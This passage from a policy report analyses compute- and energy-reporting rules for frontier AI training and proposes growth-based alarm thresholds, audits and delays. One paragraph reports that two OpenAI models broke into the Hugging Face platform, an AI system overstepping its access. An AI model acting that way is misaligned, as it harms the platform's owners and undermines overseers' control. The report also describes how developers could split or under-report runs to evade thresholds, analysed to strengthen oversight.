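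On 29 September, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Models are monitored during training and deployment, an internal team checks that monitoring, and the team and an outside auditor both report to an independent board committee. Mascellino mentions no duty to report compute or energy to the government. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The White House has since given the companies until 31 December to form the internal teams and hire auditors, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

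### Electricity reports

The EU has the most detailed reporting scheme for data centres. Under Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of IT power must report by 15 May each year on the previous calendar year. At 1,453 W per H100, 500 kW powers only about 340 chips, so the scheme should cover every EU site that could host a large training run. The reports include installed power, total energy, water, waste heat and renewable energy. The public database gives only national and EU totals. Operators must publish some information themselves, but can leave out trade secrets.

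The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) surveys utilities every year about the electricity they sell. Its Form EIA-861 divides sales into broad groups such as residential, commercial and industrial, so it doesn't show how much an individual data centre uses. In early 2024, the EIA ordered cryptocurrency miners, whose sites resemble data centres, to report their electricity use directly. An industry group and a mining company sued, and the agency withdrew the survey and agreed to destroy the data it had collected. In 2026, it began pilot surveys of data centres in a few regions.

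State laws on large electrical loads mainly concern who pays for the grid and who loses power in an emergency. The laws Texas and Oregon passed in 2025 don't require data centres to report what their computers will be used for. Texas's Senate Bill 6 applies to customers that want a connection of at least 75 MW, enough for about 43,000 H100s at a PUE of 1.2. These customers must disclose their backup generators and any similar request they have made elsewhere in the state, which helps planners avoid counting the same project twice. Oregon's law puts data centres and similar users above 20 MW in a separate price class.

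In March 2026, seven companies promised to cover the electricity costs of their data centres. The White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) describes commitments to pay for grid upgrades, and The Decoder's *Tech giants make non-binding White House pledge* says the promise is not legally binding. The payments they describe do not show how much of the power goes to training.

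British law requires large companies to state their UK energy use in their annual reports, but a company can combine all its sites into one total. China's Energy Conservation Law requires organisations that use at least 10,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year to report their energy use to the authorities. At China's standard conversion rate for electricity, that is about 81 GWh a year, or an average power draw of about 9 MW. Huawei's Horinger site, with 170 MW of IT power, would use many times that amount if it ran near capacity.

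### The rules compared

| Rule | Who or what it covers | What to report | When | Who sees it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notification | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | Within two weeks of meeting it or knowing that it will | Commission | In force, threshold under review |
| EU AI Act, documentation | General-purpose models, with some open models exempt | Training compute, time and energy | On request | AI Office and national authorities | In force |
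| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Uses and risk summaries | At release, and quarterly for internal use | Public, and the state for internal use | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | As in California, plus owners and contacts | As in California, plus a statement every two years | Public and the state | Starts January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | As in New York, plus an outside audit | As in New York, but with yearly statements and audits | Public and the state | Starts January 2027, audits from 2028 |
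| 2023 US order and Commerce proposal | Runs above 10²⁶ operations, clusters above 10²⁰ per second | Training plans, safety tests, cluster size and location | Quarterly | Commerce Department | Order revoked, proposal never finalised |
| June 2026 US order | Models chosen by the NSA director | Access to the model | Up to 30 days before wider release | Federal agencies | Voluntary |
| September 2026 accord | Frontier models of six signatories | Results of internal checks and audits | Regularly | Company boards | Voluntary |
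| EU data centre scheme | Sites with at least 500 kW of IT power | Energy, water, waste heat | Yearly | Authorities, with totals for the public | In force |
| EIA utility survey | US utilities | Sales by type of customer | Yearly | Public | In force |
| Texas SB 6 | New loads of at least 75 MW | Similar requests, backup power | Before connection | Utility and grid authorities | In force |
| British company reporting | Large companies | Total UK energy use | Yearly | Public | In force |
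| China's Energy Conservation Law | Users of about 81 GWh a year or more | Energy use | Yearly | Authorities | In force |

### A model with twenty times the compute

Suppose a large American developer used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train its last model, and on 4 January 2027 approves a run of 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training starts on 1 March and takes 100 days, and the company releases the model in the EU and the United States on 1 September. With the chips and assumptions of the earlier worked example, the run needs about 234,000 H100s, draws 280 MW and uses 670 GWh.

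| Date | Who learns something | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| By 18 January 2027 | European Commission | A model above 10²⁵ FLOP is coming, probably with a compute estimate |
| From June | The three states | A summary of any risk assessment for internal use of the finished model |
| Around August | US government, if the company volunteers | What the model can do |
| By 1 September | New York and Illinois | The company's owners and contacts |
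| 1 September | Public | The model's uses and a summary of its risks |
| 2028 | EIA | The local utility's total sales for 2027 |
| 15 May 2028 | EU authorities, if the site were in the EU | The site's total energy use for 2027 |

The Commission would hear about the run six weeks before it began and more than seven months before the release. A reluctant company might claim that it couldn't be sure of passing 10²⁵ FLOP until it did. The run would pass that level after about 30 hours, so even then the notice would be due by 16 March, with 85 days of training left.

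To recognise the twentyfold jump, the Commission would have to compare the new estimate with its records for the previous model. The guidelines accept errors of up to 30% in a compute estimate. Even if one figure were 30% too high and the other 30% too low, the estimated ratio would be about 11 or 37, so the jump would still be obvious. If the company had shown only that each model exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission would have to ask for the documentation.

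The three states would learn only that the company had crossed 10²⁶ FLOP. Its name would appear for the first time on the lists in New York and Illinois, which would be a useful sign to a monitor but could happen only once for each company. Because the company trains elsewhere, it might not have to file in either state until it released the model there.

The abandoned Commerce Department rule would have been slower than the EU's, since notice of the company's first-quarter decision would not have been due until mid-April. But the Commerce rule would also have covered the cluster, because 234,000 H100s can perform 2.3 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 16-bit precision, more than twice the threshold.

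A Texas utility might have learned about the 280 MW site years earlier, when the owner asked for a connection. If the company rented an existing site or moved chips from other work, it would not need a new connection, so the utility would have nothing to report.

If the company never releases the model, it might not have to report anything to the Commission. The AI Act applies to models on the EU market, and its recitals largely exclude models that a company uses only for its own research. The state laws do cover internal use, so California could still receive a confidential risk summary, without learning how large the run was.

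### Growth as a trigger

None of these rules is triggered by a developer's compute growing by a certain factor. If the company had gone from 4 × 10²³ to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the jump would also have been twentyfold, but the company would not have had to notify anyone. If it had gone from 2 × 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, it would have had to notify the Commission about the new model, but it would already have been on the state lists. The 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP run would be four times the reported size of GPT-6 Astra's, yet the state laws would treat the resulting model like any other above 10²⁶ FLOP.

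New York and Illinois require a new disclosure statement after a "material change" to the information in the old one. That information covers ownership and contacts, so a larger training run would not count as one unless the states also asked for compute figures.

Companies' own safety policies have come closer to a growth rule. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute doubled. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy called for them at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework aimed for them at every sixfold increase. A twentyfold rise in effective compute would pass four checkpoints under OpenAI's rule, two under Anthropic's and one under Google DeepMind's. These policies required the companies to test their models, but not to tell a government that they had reached a checkpoint.

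State law can make such a promise enforceable. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a civil penalty. The developer could still remove a growth rule from its framework, but it must publish any materially changed version, with its reasons, within 30 days.

The AI Act's documentation requirement is the only one in the table that separates the energy used to train a model from a site's other energy use. The rules for data centres and utilities do not require training energy to be reported separately, so a training run that replaced customer traffic on the same chips might not change a site's yearly energy total.

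### Compliance and voluntary disclosure

Little public evidence exists on how well companies are complying, partly because many of the duties are new. The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. The first annual report from California's Office of Emergency Services is due in January 2027 and will cover safety incidents but not compute.

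The Commission may also depend on what companies choose to announce. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports a complaint from Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament. He said the EU learned from a company blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

Most leading developers signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, which does not contain the form for compute and energy. Both must still keep the documentation the Act requires, but they can choose the format, which could make their figures harder to compare.

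Meta has nonetheless published some of the most useful data. It disclosed that it trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens using 30.8 million H100-hours. The first two figures give 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 35% of what the chips could have done at peak output in that time. EPRI considers that level of utilisation typical. At 1.2 kWh per chip-hour, the run used about 37 GWh. An outsider can therefore check Meta's figures against each other, and would notice if the next model used twenty times as much.

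OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. In August 2025, Google reported that a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours, a figure that excluded training. OpenAI and Anthropic published their pretraining losses in late 2026, which revealed more about their progress than about the size of their runs. Investors sometimes get information that regulators have not required. SpaceX's stock-market filing named the data centre where it was training Grok 5, months before any of the three states could expect a transparency report on the model.

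## Designing thresholds, alarms and disclosure

A law meant to catch extreme jumps must specify which number triggers a duty, when the developer must report, who receives the report and how anyone can check it. The laws now in force use fixed thresholds and do not account for growth. Some critics doubt that training compute should trigger legal duties at all.

### Compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker argued against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), she questions whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Events have partly supported her, because the thresholds in the three American state laws miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

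*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) adds that a model below a threshold could match one above it if users use more compute for each answer. Counting inference compute toward the threshold would not easily fix this, because the total would then depend on how people use the model. The problem has limits, though, because a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual inference compute might be unable to use most of it well.

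Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk but defend it as a first filter. In their scheme, a regulator uses the threshold to choose which models to examine, and test results to determine which safety measures the developer must take. Compute suits the initial selection because a developer can estimate it before training, calculate it at little expense and let others check it. Training cost also rises with compute, so the burden falls on well-funded companies. At 40% utilisation and an assumed $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million. Capability tests and user numbers may be better indicators of risk, but they are unavailable until the model exists.

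Later evidence has weakened part of this defence. Heim and Koessler thought improvements after pretraining were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of compute scaling, but OpenAI's o3 is far more capable than GPT-4o despite having about the same pretraining loss. A compute filter therefore needs to be paired with one based on capability. The argument for using compute as a first filter still holds for jumps in compute, since a regulator has good reason to ask about an enormous run even if some small runs are also dangerous. This argument supports using compute to trigger questions much more than it supports using compute to trigger bans.

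### Fixed, rising and frontier-relative thresholds

More models exceed a fixed threshold every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP in three scenarios, which differ in investment and in how many developers stay near the frontier.

| Scenario | Models by the start of 2027 | Models by 2030 |
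|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

The count includes only separate training runs, so a base model and the reasoning model made from it count as one. A law that treats each released version as a new model would cover more. But lawyers writing about the Illinois law in 2026 still counted only a handful of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, so the conservative scenario looks closest so far. Kumar and Manning similarly forecast 45 to 148 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

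Whether to raise or lower a threshold depends on its purpose. If efficiency triples every year, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2029 will be as capable as one trained with 9 × 10²⁶ in 2027. A regulator who wants to cover every model above a given capability must therefore divide the threshold by three each year, but one with a fixed number of staff must raise it, or more models will cross it than the staff can review. According to Heim and Koessler, evidence that the covered models are harmless would also justify raising the threshold, while more capable attackers or a less prepared society would justify lowering it.

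A threshold that rises on a schedule can overtake the largest training runs. Suppose it starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and rises fivefold a year, while the largest run starts at 10²⁷ FLOP and doubles each year. After about two and a half years, no new run would be large enough for the law to cover.

Tying the threshold to the largest run avoids this. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. An agency can plan for that workload. But a company can't be expected to know its rivals' compute, so the regulator would have to announce the threshold. With GPT-6 Astra's reported 10²⁷ FLOP as the record, the threshold for 2027 would be 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as the state thresholds.

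A relative threshold can also fail after an extreme jump. If one developer trained a model with 100 times the record compute, the threshold would rise a hundredfold and release all other developers from their duties, just when the regulator most needed to know whether they were attempting similar jumps. Capping the threshold's yearly rise, say at fivefold, would prevent this.

It makes sense to use two thresholds. A fixed threshold can trigger a short filing, which takes little work even if hundreds of models qualify. A capped threshold set relative to the frontier can identify which developers need expensive scrutiny, such as outside evaluation.

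### A trigger based on growth

A growth trigger compares a new run with earlier ones. On the exponential model used earlier for the ratio of each record to the last, a new record has about a 10% chance of being more than five times the old one, and a 3.6% chance of being more than ten times. Multiplying by the number of records a year gives the expected number of alarms:

alarms a year = records a year × P(ratio > alarm level)

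| Alarm level (multiple of last record) | Alarms a year at 3 records a year | Alarms a year at 1.5 records a year | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | Query |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 | Audit |
| 30 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Delay |

The first row is fairly reliable. Since 2018, GPT-4 and Grok 3 have each exceeded five times the previous record, and FLAN did too if its doubtful figure is right, so a fivefold alarm would have sounded two or three times in eight years. The lower rows depend on the assumed distribution. With a lognormal distribution instead, and three records a year, a tenfold alarm would sound about once in 33 years.

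An alarm set at five times the trend would not have gone off for GPT-4 or Grok 3, because each followed a long gap without a new record. But the trend becomes a poor baseline when growth slows. Extended from Grok 4 at fivefold growth a year, it reaches 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in January 2027, so the alarm would sound only at 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 28 times the compute reported for GPT-6 Astra. A regulator should therefore query any run above five times the last record, and use the trend to help decide how much the developer's answer matters.

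The same test should apply to each developer's own largest run, since a company can make an extreme jump without setting an industry record. If ten developers each set a company record once a year, and the same tail applied to their jumps, the regulator would send about one query a year and order an audit about once in three years, which is a small workload for an agency. Newcomers have no earlier run to compare with, so the regulator should query any newcomer that plans to pass the fixed threshold.

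Companies could try to stay just under a growth trigger by splitting a large increase into smaller steps. Two 4.9-fold increases, for example, produce a 24-fold increase without setting off a fivefold alarm. Comparing each run with the developer's largest run as of twelve months earlier would catch most of these cases. A developer could also overstate today's run to make next year's increase look smaller, so the regulator has reason to check reports that seem too high as well as those that seem too low.

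### What a false alarm costs

A response to an alarm is worth making if

probability that it prevents the loss × size of the loss > cost of the response

Suppose that an undetected jump could cause $10 billion of damage. A query that takes $50,000 of staff time would break even if it had a 1 in 200,000 chance of preventing that damage, and a $5 million audit would break even at 1 in 2,000. Delaying a training run for 30 days would need a chance of about 2%, because leaving the 146,000 chips from the earlier example idle for that long, at $2 per chip-hour, would cost about $210 million. The operator could lower that cost by giving the chips other work, but the delay could still put it behind competitors.

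All these figures are invented except the number of chips, and estimates of the damage from a missed jump could differ a thousandfold. The order of the responses does not depend on the figures, so queries can be frequent, audits occasional and delays very rare. A regulator who delayed every run that was five times the last record would have delayed GPT-4 and Grok 3, although both were on trend.

Measurement error can cause false alarms or hide real jumps, even when developers report their own figures. If reports may be wrong by 30%, as the European Commission allows, a reported tenfold jump could actually be anywhere from 5.4-fold to 18.6-fold. Honest errors could therefore keep an 18-fold jump just under the audit level, though it would still trigger a query.

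### Notice and waiting periods

A regulator can ask for notice before, during or after a training run. Notice before the run leaves the most room to respond, but the reported figure is only a forecast, and developers change their plans. Notice afterwards gives an exact figure, but by then the model already exists. A law should therefore require both reports, with an update in between if the forecast grows by more than the 30% margin. The first report should be due a fixed period before training starts, because logs and power meters can show when a run started. The EU's deadline runs from when the developer knows that its model will pass the threshold, and the developer and regulator could disagree about when that was.

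Delay can also come after training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (30 November 2026) proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. He opposes stopping or pausing development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". The speed limit would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Parekh describes.

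The wait may delay superintelligence by less than one might expect. Gould and Bostock (2026) simulated it in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays were this short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. The result comes from a single model of a process that nobody has observed, but the explanation is plausible.

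A wait can still give evaluators time with the model before it helps build the next one. They need that time most when the new model is much larger than the last, since tests for the old model may miss what the new one can do. Amodei's wait would apply to every new frontier model. With a growth trigger, the ordinary wait could stay short, perhaps Anthropic's 14 days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days could apply only to models that follow an extreme jump.

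### The charge of regulatory capture

The plan was poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The charge is that an established company is asking for rules that it can afford to follow but its rivals can't.

How well this argument fits depends on the rule. A filing on training compute costs almost nothing next to a $140 million run, and only companies that can afford the run have to file. Embedded evaluators and detailed risk assessments involve larger fixed costs, which burden a challenger more than a leader. A required wait before internal use, by contrast, hurts the company with the strongest new model most. Sacks has a better case on who writes the standards, because if evaluators learn their methods inside two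 or three leading companies, the rules may come to suit how those companies work.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime. Companies would then pay for the harm their products cause. The EU's strict version of such rules starts on 9 December 2026. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful without requiring officials to understand the technology. But courts act after the harm, and no company can pay for damage greater than its assets. Liability also does not warn grid planners or anyone else of a jump. A country could have both liability and an approval regime, and a record of each training run's compute would help a court establish what the developer knew.

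### Which runs count together

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". Applying one is less simple, because it requires defining a single training run. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists four loopholes that Pistillo and Villalobos identified. A developer can fine-tune an existing model using less compute than the threshold, transfer a larger model's abilities through distillation, enlarge a model after its initial training, or move work from training to inference.

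Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining in 2024, and at most 14% in the largest case they knew, apart from one small robotics model. They also pointed out that many downstream companies fine-tune the same model, so the total would need constant revision. Reinforcement learning has since become a major part of training, and a total that omits it could miss a jump. Counting each company's own later training, but not its customers', would avoid the constant revision.

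A workable set of rules could be as follows:

- A model's total includes all the compute that went into its weights, starting with the first pretraining run, wherever the chips were.
- Reinforcement learning and private synthetic data count towards the total.
- A larger model used for distillation gets its own filing, even if the developer never releases it. The smaller model's filing names it, and the two totals stay separate.
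- If a developer merges several models into one, it adds their totals and counts any shared ancestor once.
- Companies under common ownership, and contractors working for them, count as one developer.

Suppose a developer pretrains a base model with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and makes two products from it, each with a further 10²⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning. Each product's total is 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the developer's total is 8 × 10²⁶. Adding the two product totals would give 14 × 10²⁶ because it would count the base model twice. If filings identify the model each product was built from, a regulator can calculate both the product totals and the developer's total. These rules don't close the inference loophole, so the regulator would also need capability tests and a separate report on the company's total compute.

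### Who sees the figures

Developers have reason to keep some of this information secret. The number of parameters and tokens reveals how a company designs its models. Chip-hours combined with training compute reveal utilisation, which shows how good the company's engineers are. The compute total alone reveals little except the budget. A regulator can detect a jump from that total, so the company need not disclose its model design.

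A trusted intermediary, such as an auditor or one of the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan, could inspect the logs and confirm the total without copying the details. Alternatively, the intermediary could tell the regulator only when a run crossed an alarm level. That would protect secrets better, but the regulator could no longer follow the trend or notice the intermediary's mistakes.

A single register of every developer's planned training runs would create its own risks, because it would be valuable to foreign spies and to investors. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns more generally that controlling compute can centralise power over an increasingly important technology, and recommends careful scoping. For a jump monitor, that means collecting few fields from few companies and setting a date for deleting the data.

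Publishing the alarm level can reveal the secret size of the record training run. If the alarm were set at five times the record and a regulator announced that it would query any run above 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, readers could work out that the record was 10²⁷ FLOP. Every run above the fixed threshold requires a filing anyway, so the regulator can apply the growth test itself and keep the exact level private. Any frontier-relative threshold it publishes should be a round number.

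The public should still get some of this information, because if only officials know the figures, nobody else can tell whether they reacted to a jump. Publishing each model's compute some months after release, in bands half an order of magnitude wide, would let anyone estimate the developer's figure to within a factor of 1.8, whereas Epoch AI's "confident" estimates are accurate only to within a factor of three. The delay would help keep competitors from learning a developer's plans while that knowledge was still useful to them.

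### Checking what developers report

Current rules rely on developers to report honestly. Ansari finds that none of the EU, the UK and the United States has an independent technical way to confirm that reported compute is accurate or that developers have disclosed every training run.

The temptation to under-report depends on the penalty. Parshall uses a standard result from the theory of inspections, in which a rational company cheats only if

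probability of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by hiding a run. The chance of being caught would have to reach 98% to deter it if the fine were California's maximum of $1 million for a violation, but only 8% if the fine were the $600 million that the EU could impose on a company with a turnover of $20 billion. A large fine can therefore replace a great deal of inspection, provided that companies believe the authority would impose it.

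Simple cross-checks would catch crude under-reporting. If a developer used 350 million H100-hours to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and reported the chip-hours accurately but only 10²⁶ FLOP, its report would imply a utilisation of 8%, when large runs typically reach 30–40%. To hide the run, the developer would have to falsify the chip-hours too, and a cloud company's bills or the site's electricity meter might then contradict them. Cloud companies already record chip types and chip-hours to charge for them. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which these companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. Developers that own their chips have no cloud company keeping these records, so an auditor would need their purchase records and meter readings.

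Hardware could eventually provide stronger proof. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement by how ready they are.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring, physical inspections |
| Near term | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registries, software checks on a chip's location |
| Needs research | Counters on the chip that measure FLOP, cryptographic proof of training, built-in off-switches |
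| Speculative | Training runs that start only if several parties approve them cryptographically |

The mechanisms most needed for a treaty between rivals are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. If chip makers began in January 2027, they would come into general use sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035. A domestic reporting law could take effect sooner, because bills, meters and inspections are enough to check a company that mostly cooperates. Ansari also argues that governance hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard.

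### A treaty limit and distributed training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) is the most restrictive detailed proposal. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of the compute reported for GPT-6 Astra. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and their inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips.

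Such a treaty would make every extreme jump a violation, so nobody would have to argue about trends. Its limits would need constant tightening, however, because training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP five years from now would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. The agreement therefore restricts AI research as well as training, which makes it far more intrusive than a reporting law. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, and might expose sensitive information. They also accept that governments could abuse its powers, but think that uncontrolled development carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. Whether the treaty's benefits outweigh these drawbacks depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. They concede that the political will does not exist, and propose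 starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. A compute-reporting scheme could be that first stage, and governments that reject the rest of the plan could adopt it too.

Registration limits are based on the assumption that large training runs need large clusters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) argues that this is becoming less true, because newer methods let distant groups of chips train one model while exchanging much less data. It concludes that a determined developer could exceed existing thresholds without any single site having to register. For now, the extra cost makes distributed training unattractive to anyone who is free to build a normal data centre. The conclusion also relies on extrapolation, since the largest published distributed run used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

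Rahman does not think the gap defeats compute governance. Chip registries, rewards for whistleblowers, challenge inspections and ordinary intelligence work could together make such runs detectable again. Larger runs spread over more sites are also easier to detect, because inspectors need to find only one of the sites. Parshall estimates that raising the chance of finding such a run from 95% to 99% takes only about 1.4 times as many inspections. Distributed training is therefore a serious problem for a treaty that bans runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, but a smaller one for a monitor looking for runs several times larger than any before.

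A reporting law should account for training runs split across sites. A law that requires sites to be registered could miss a run spread over five campuses, even if the developer wasn't trying to hide it. Requiring the developer to report the whole run avoids this problem for every company that obeys the law.

### A worked regime

These choices fit together in a fairly short law. The numbers are a starting point, and the regulator would adjust them.

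| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who files | Any developer planning a run above 10²⁶ FLOP, released or not |
| Data sent to the regulator | Run and parent models, start and end dates, compute for each stage, number format, sites, energy |
| Data kept for the auditor | Chip types, chip-hours, utilisation, training logs |
| Frequency | Forecast 30 days before the start, update if it rises by 30%, final figures 30 days after the end, total company compute every quarter |
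| Query | Above 5 times the industry record, or the developer's largest run of a year earlier, or any newcomer |
| Audit | Above 10 times either one, or above 5 times the trend |
| Delay | Above 30 times the industry record, or refusal of an audit: up to 60 days before the model's internal use |
| Recipients | Regulator for totals, independent auditor for details, public for half-order-of-magnitude bands six months after release |
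| Review | Every January, with expiry after three years unless legislators renew it |

The delay would end early if tests found no serious danger. Heim and Koessler accept compute-based precautions provided that tests can lift them in this way. With the record at 10²⁷ FLOP, the delay level would be 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about twice what Colossus 2 could do in nine months with 16-bit arithmetic. The regulator would learn from a filing that large about both the run and computing capacity that nobody had counted.

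The developer in the earlier example, whose last model took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, plans to start a run of 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 1 March 2027. Its forecast would be due on 30 January. The planned run is 20 times its largest so far, which would trigger an audit, but it is below the industry record and would not trigger a delay. The auditor would check that 234,000 H100s working for 100 days supply about 560 million chip-hours, that these yield 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation, and that the site's meters show roughly 670 GWh. If the developer decided in May to extend the run to 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the 50% increase would require an update. The extended run would also exceed the industry record, but only by a fifth.

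Training would end on 9 June without the extension, and the final figures would be due a month later. If the company released the model on 1 September, the public would learn on 1 March 2028 that training it took between 3 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP.

The first review, in January 2028, should compare the number of alarms with the number expected. If there were three industry-wide queries in the first year, compared with the model's prediction of at most 0.3, it would mean that the tail is heavier than assumed or that growth has sped up. The regulator should also publish how many queries had an ordinary explanation and what the audits cost. If capability tests had found dangerous models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the regulator would have to lower the filing threshold, regardless of the effect on the number of filings.
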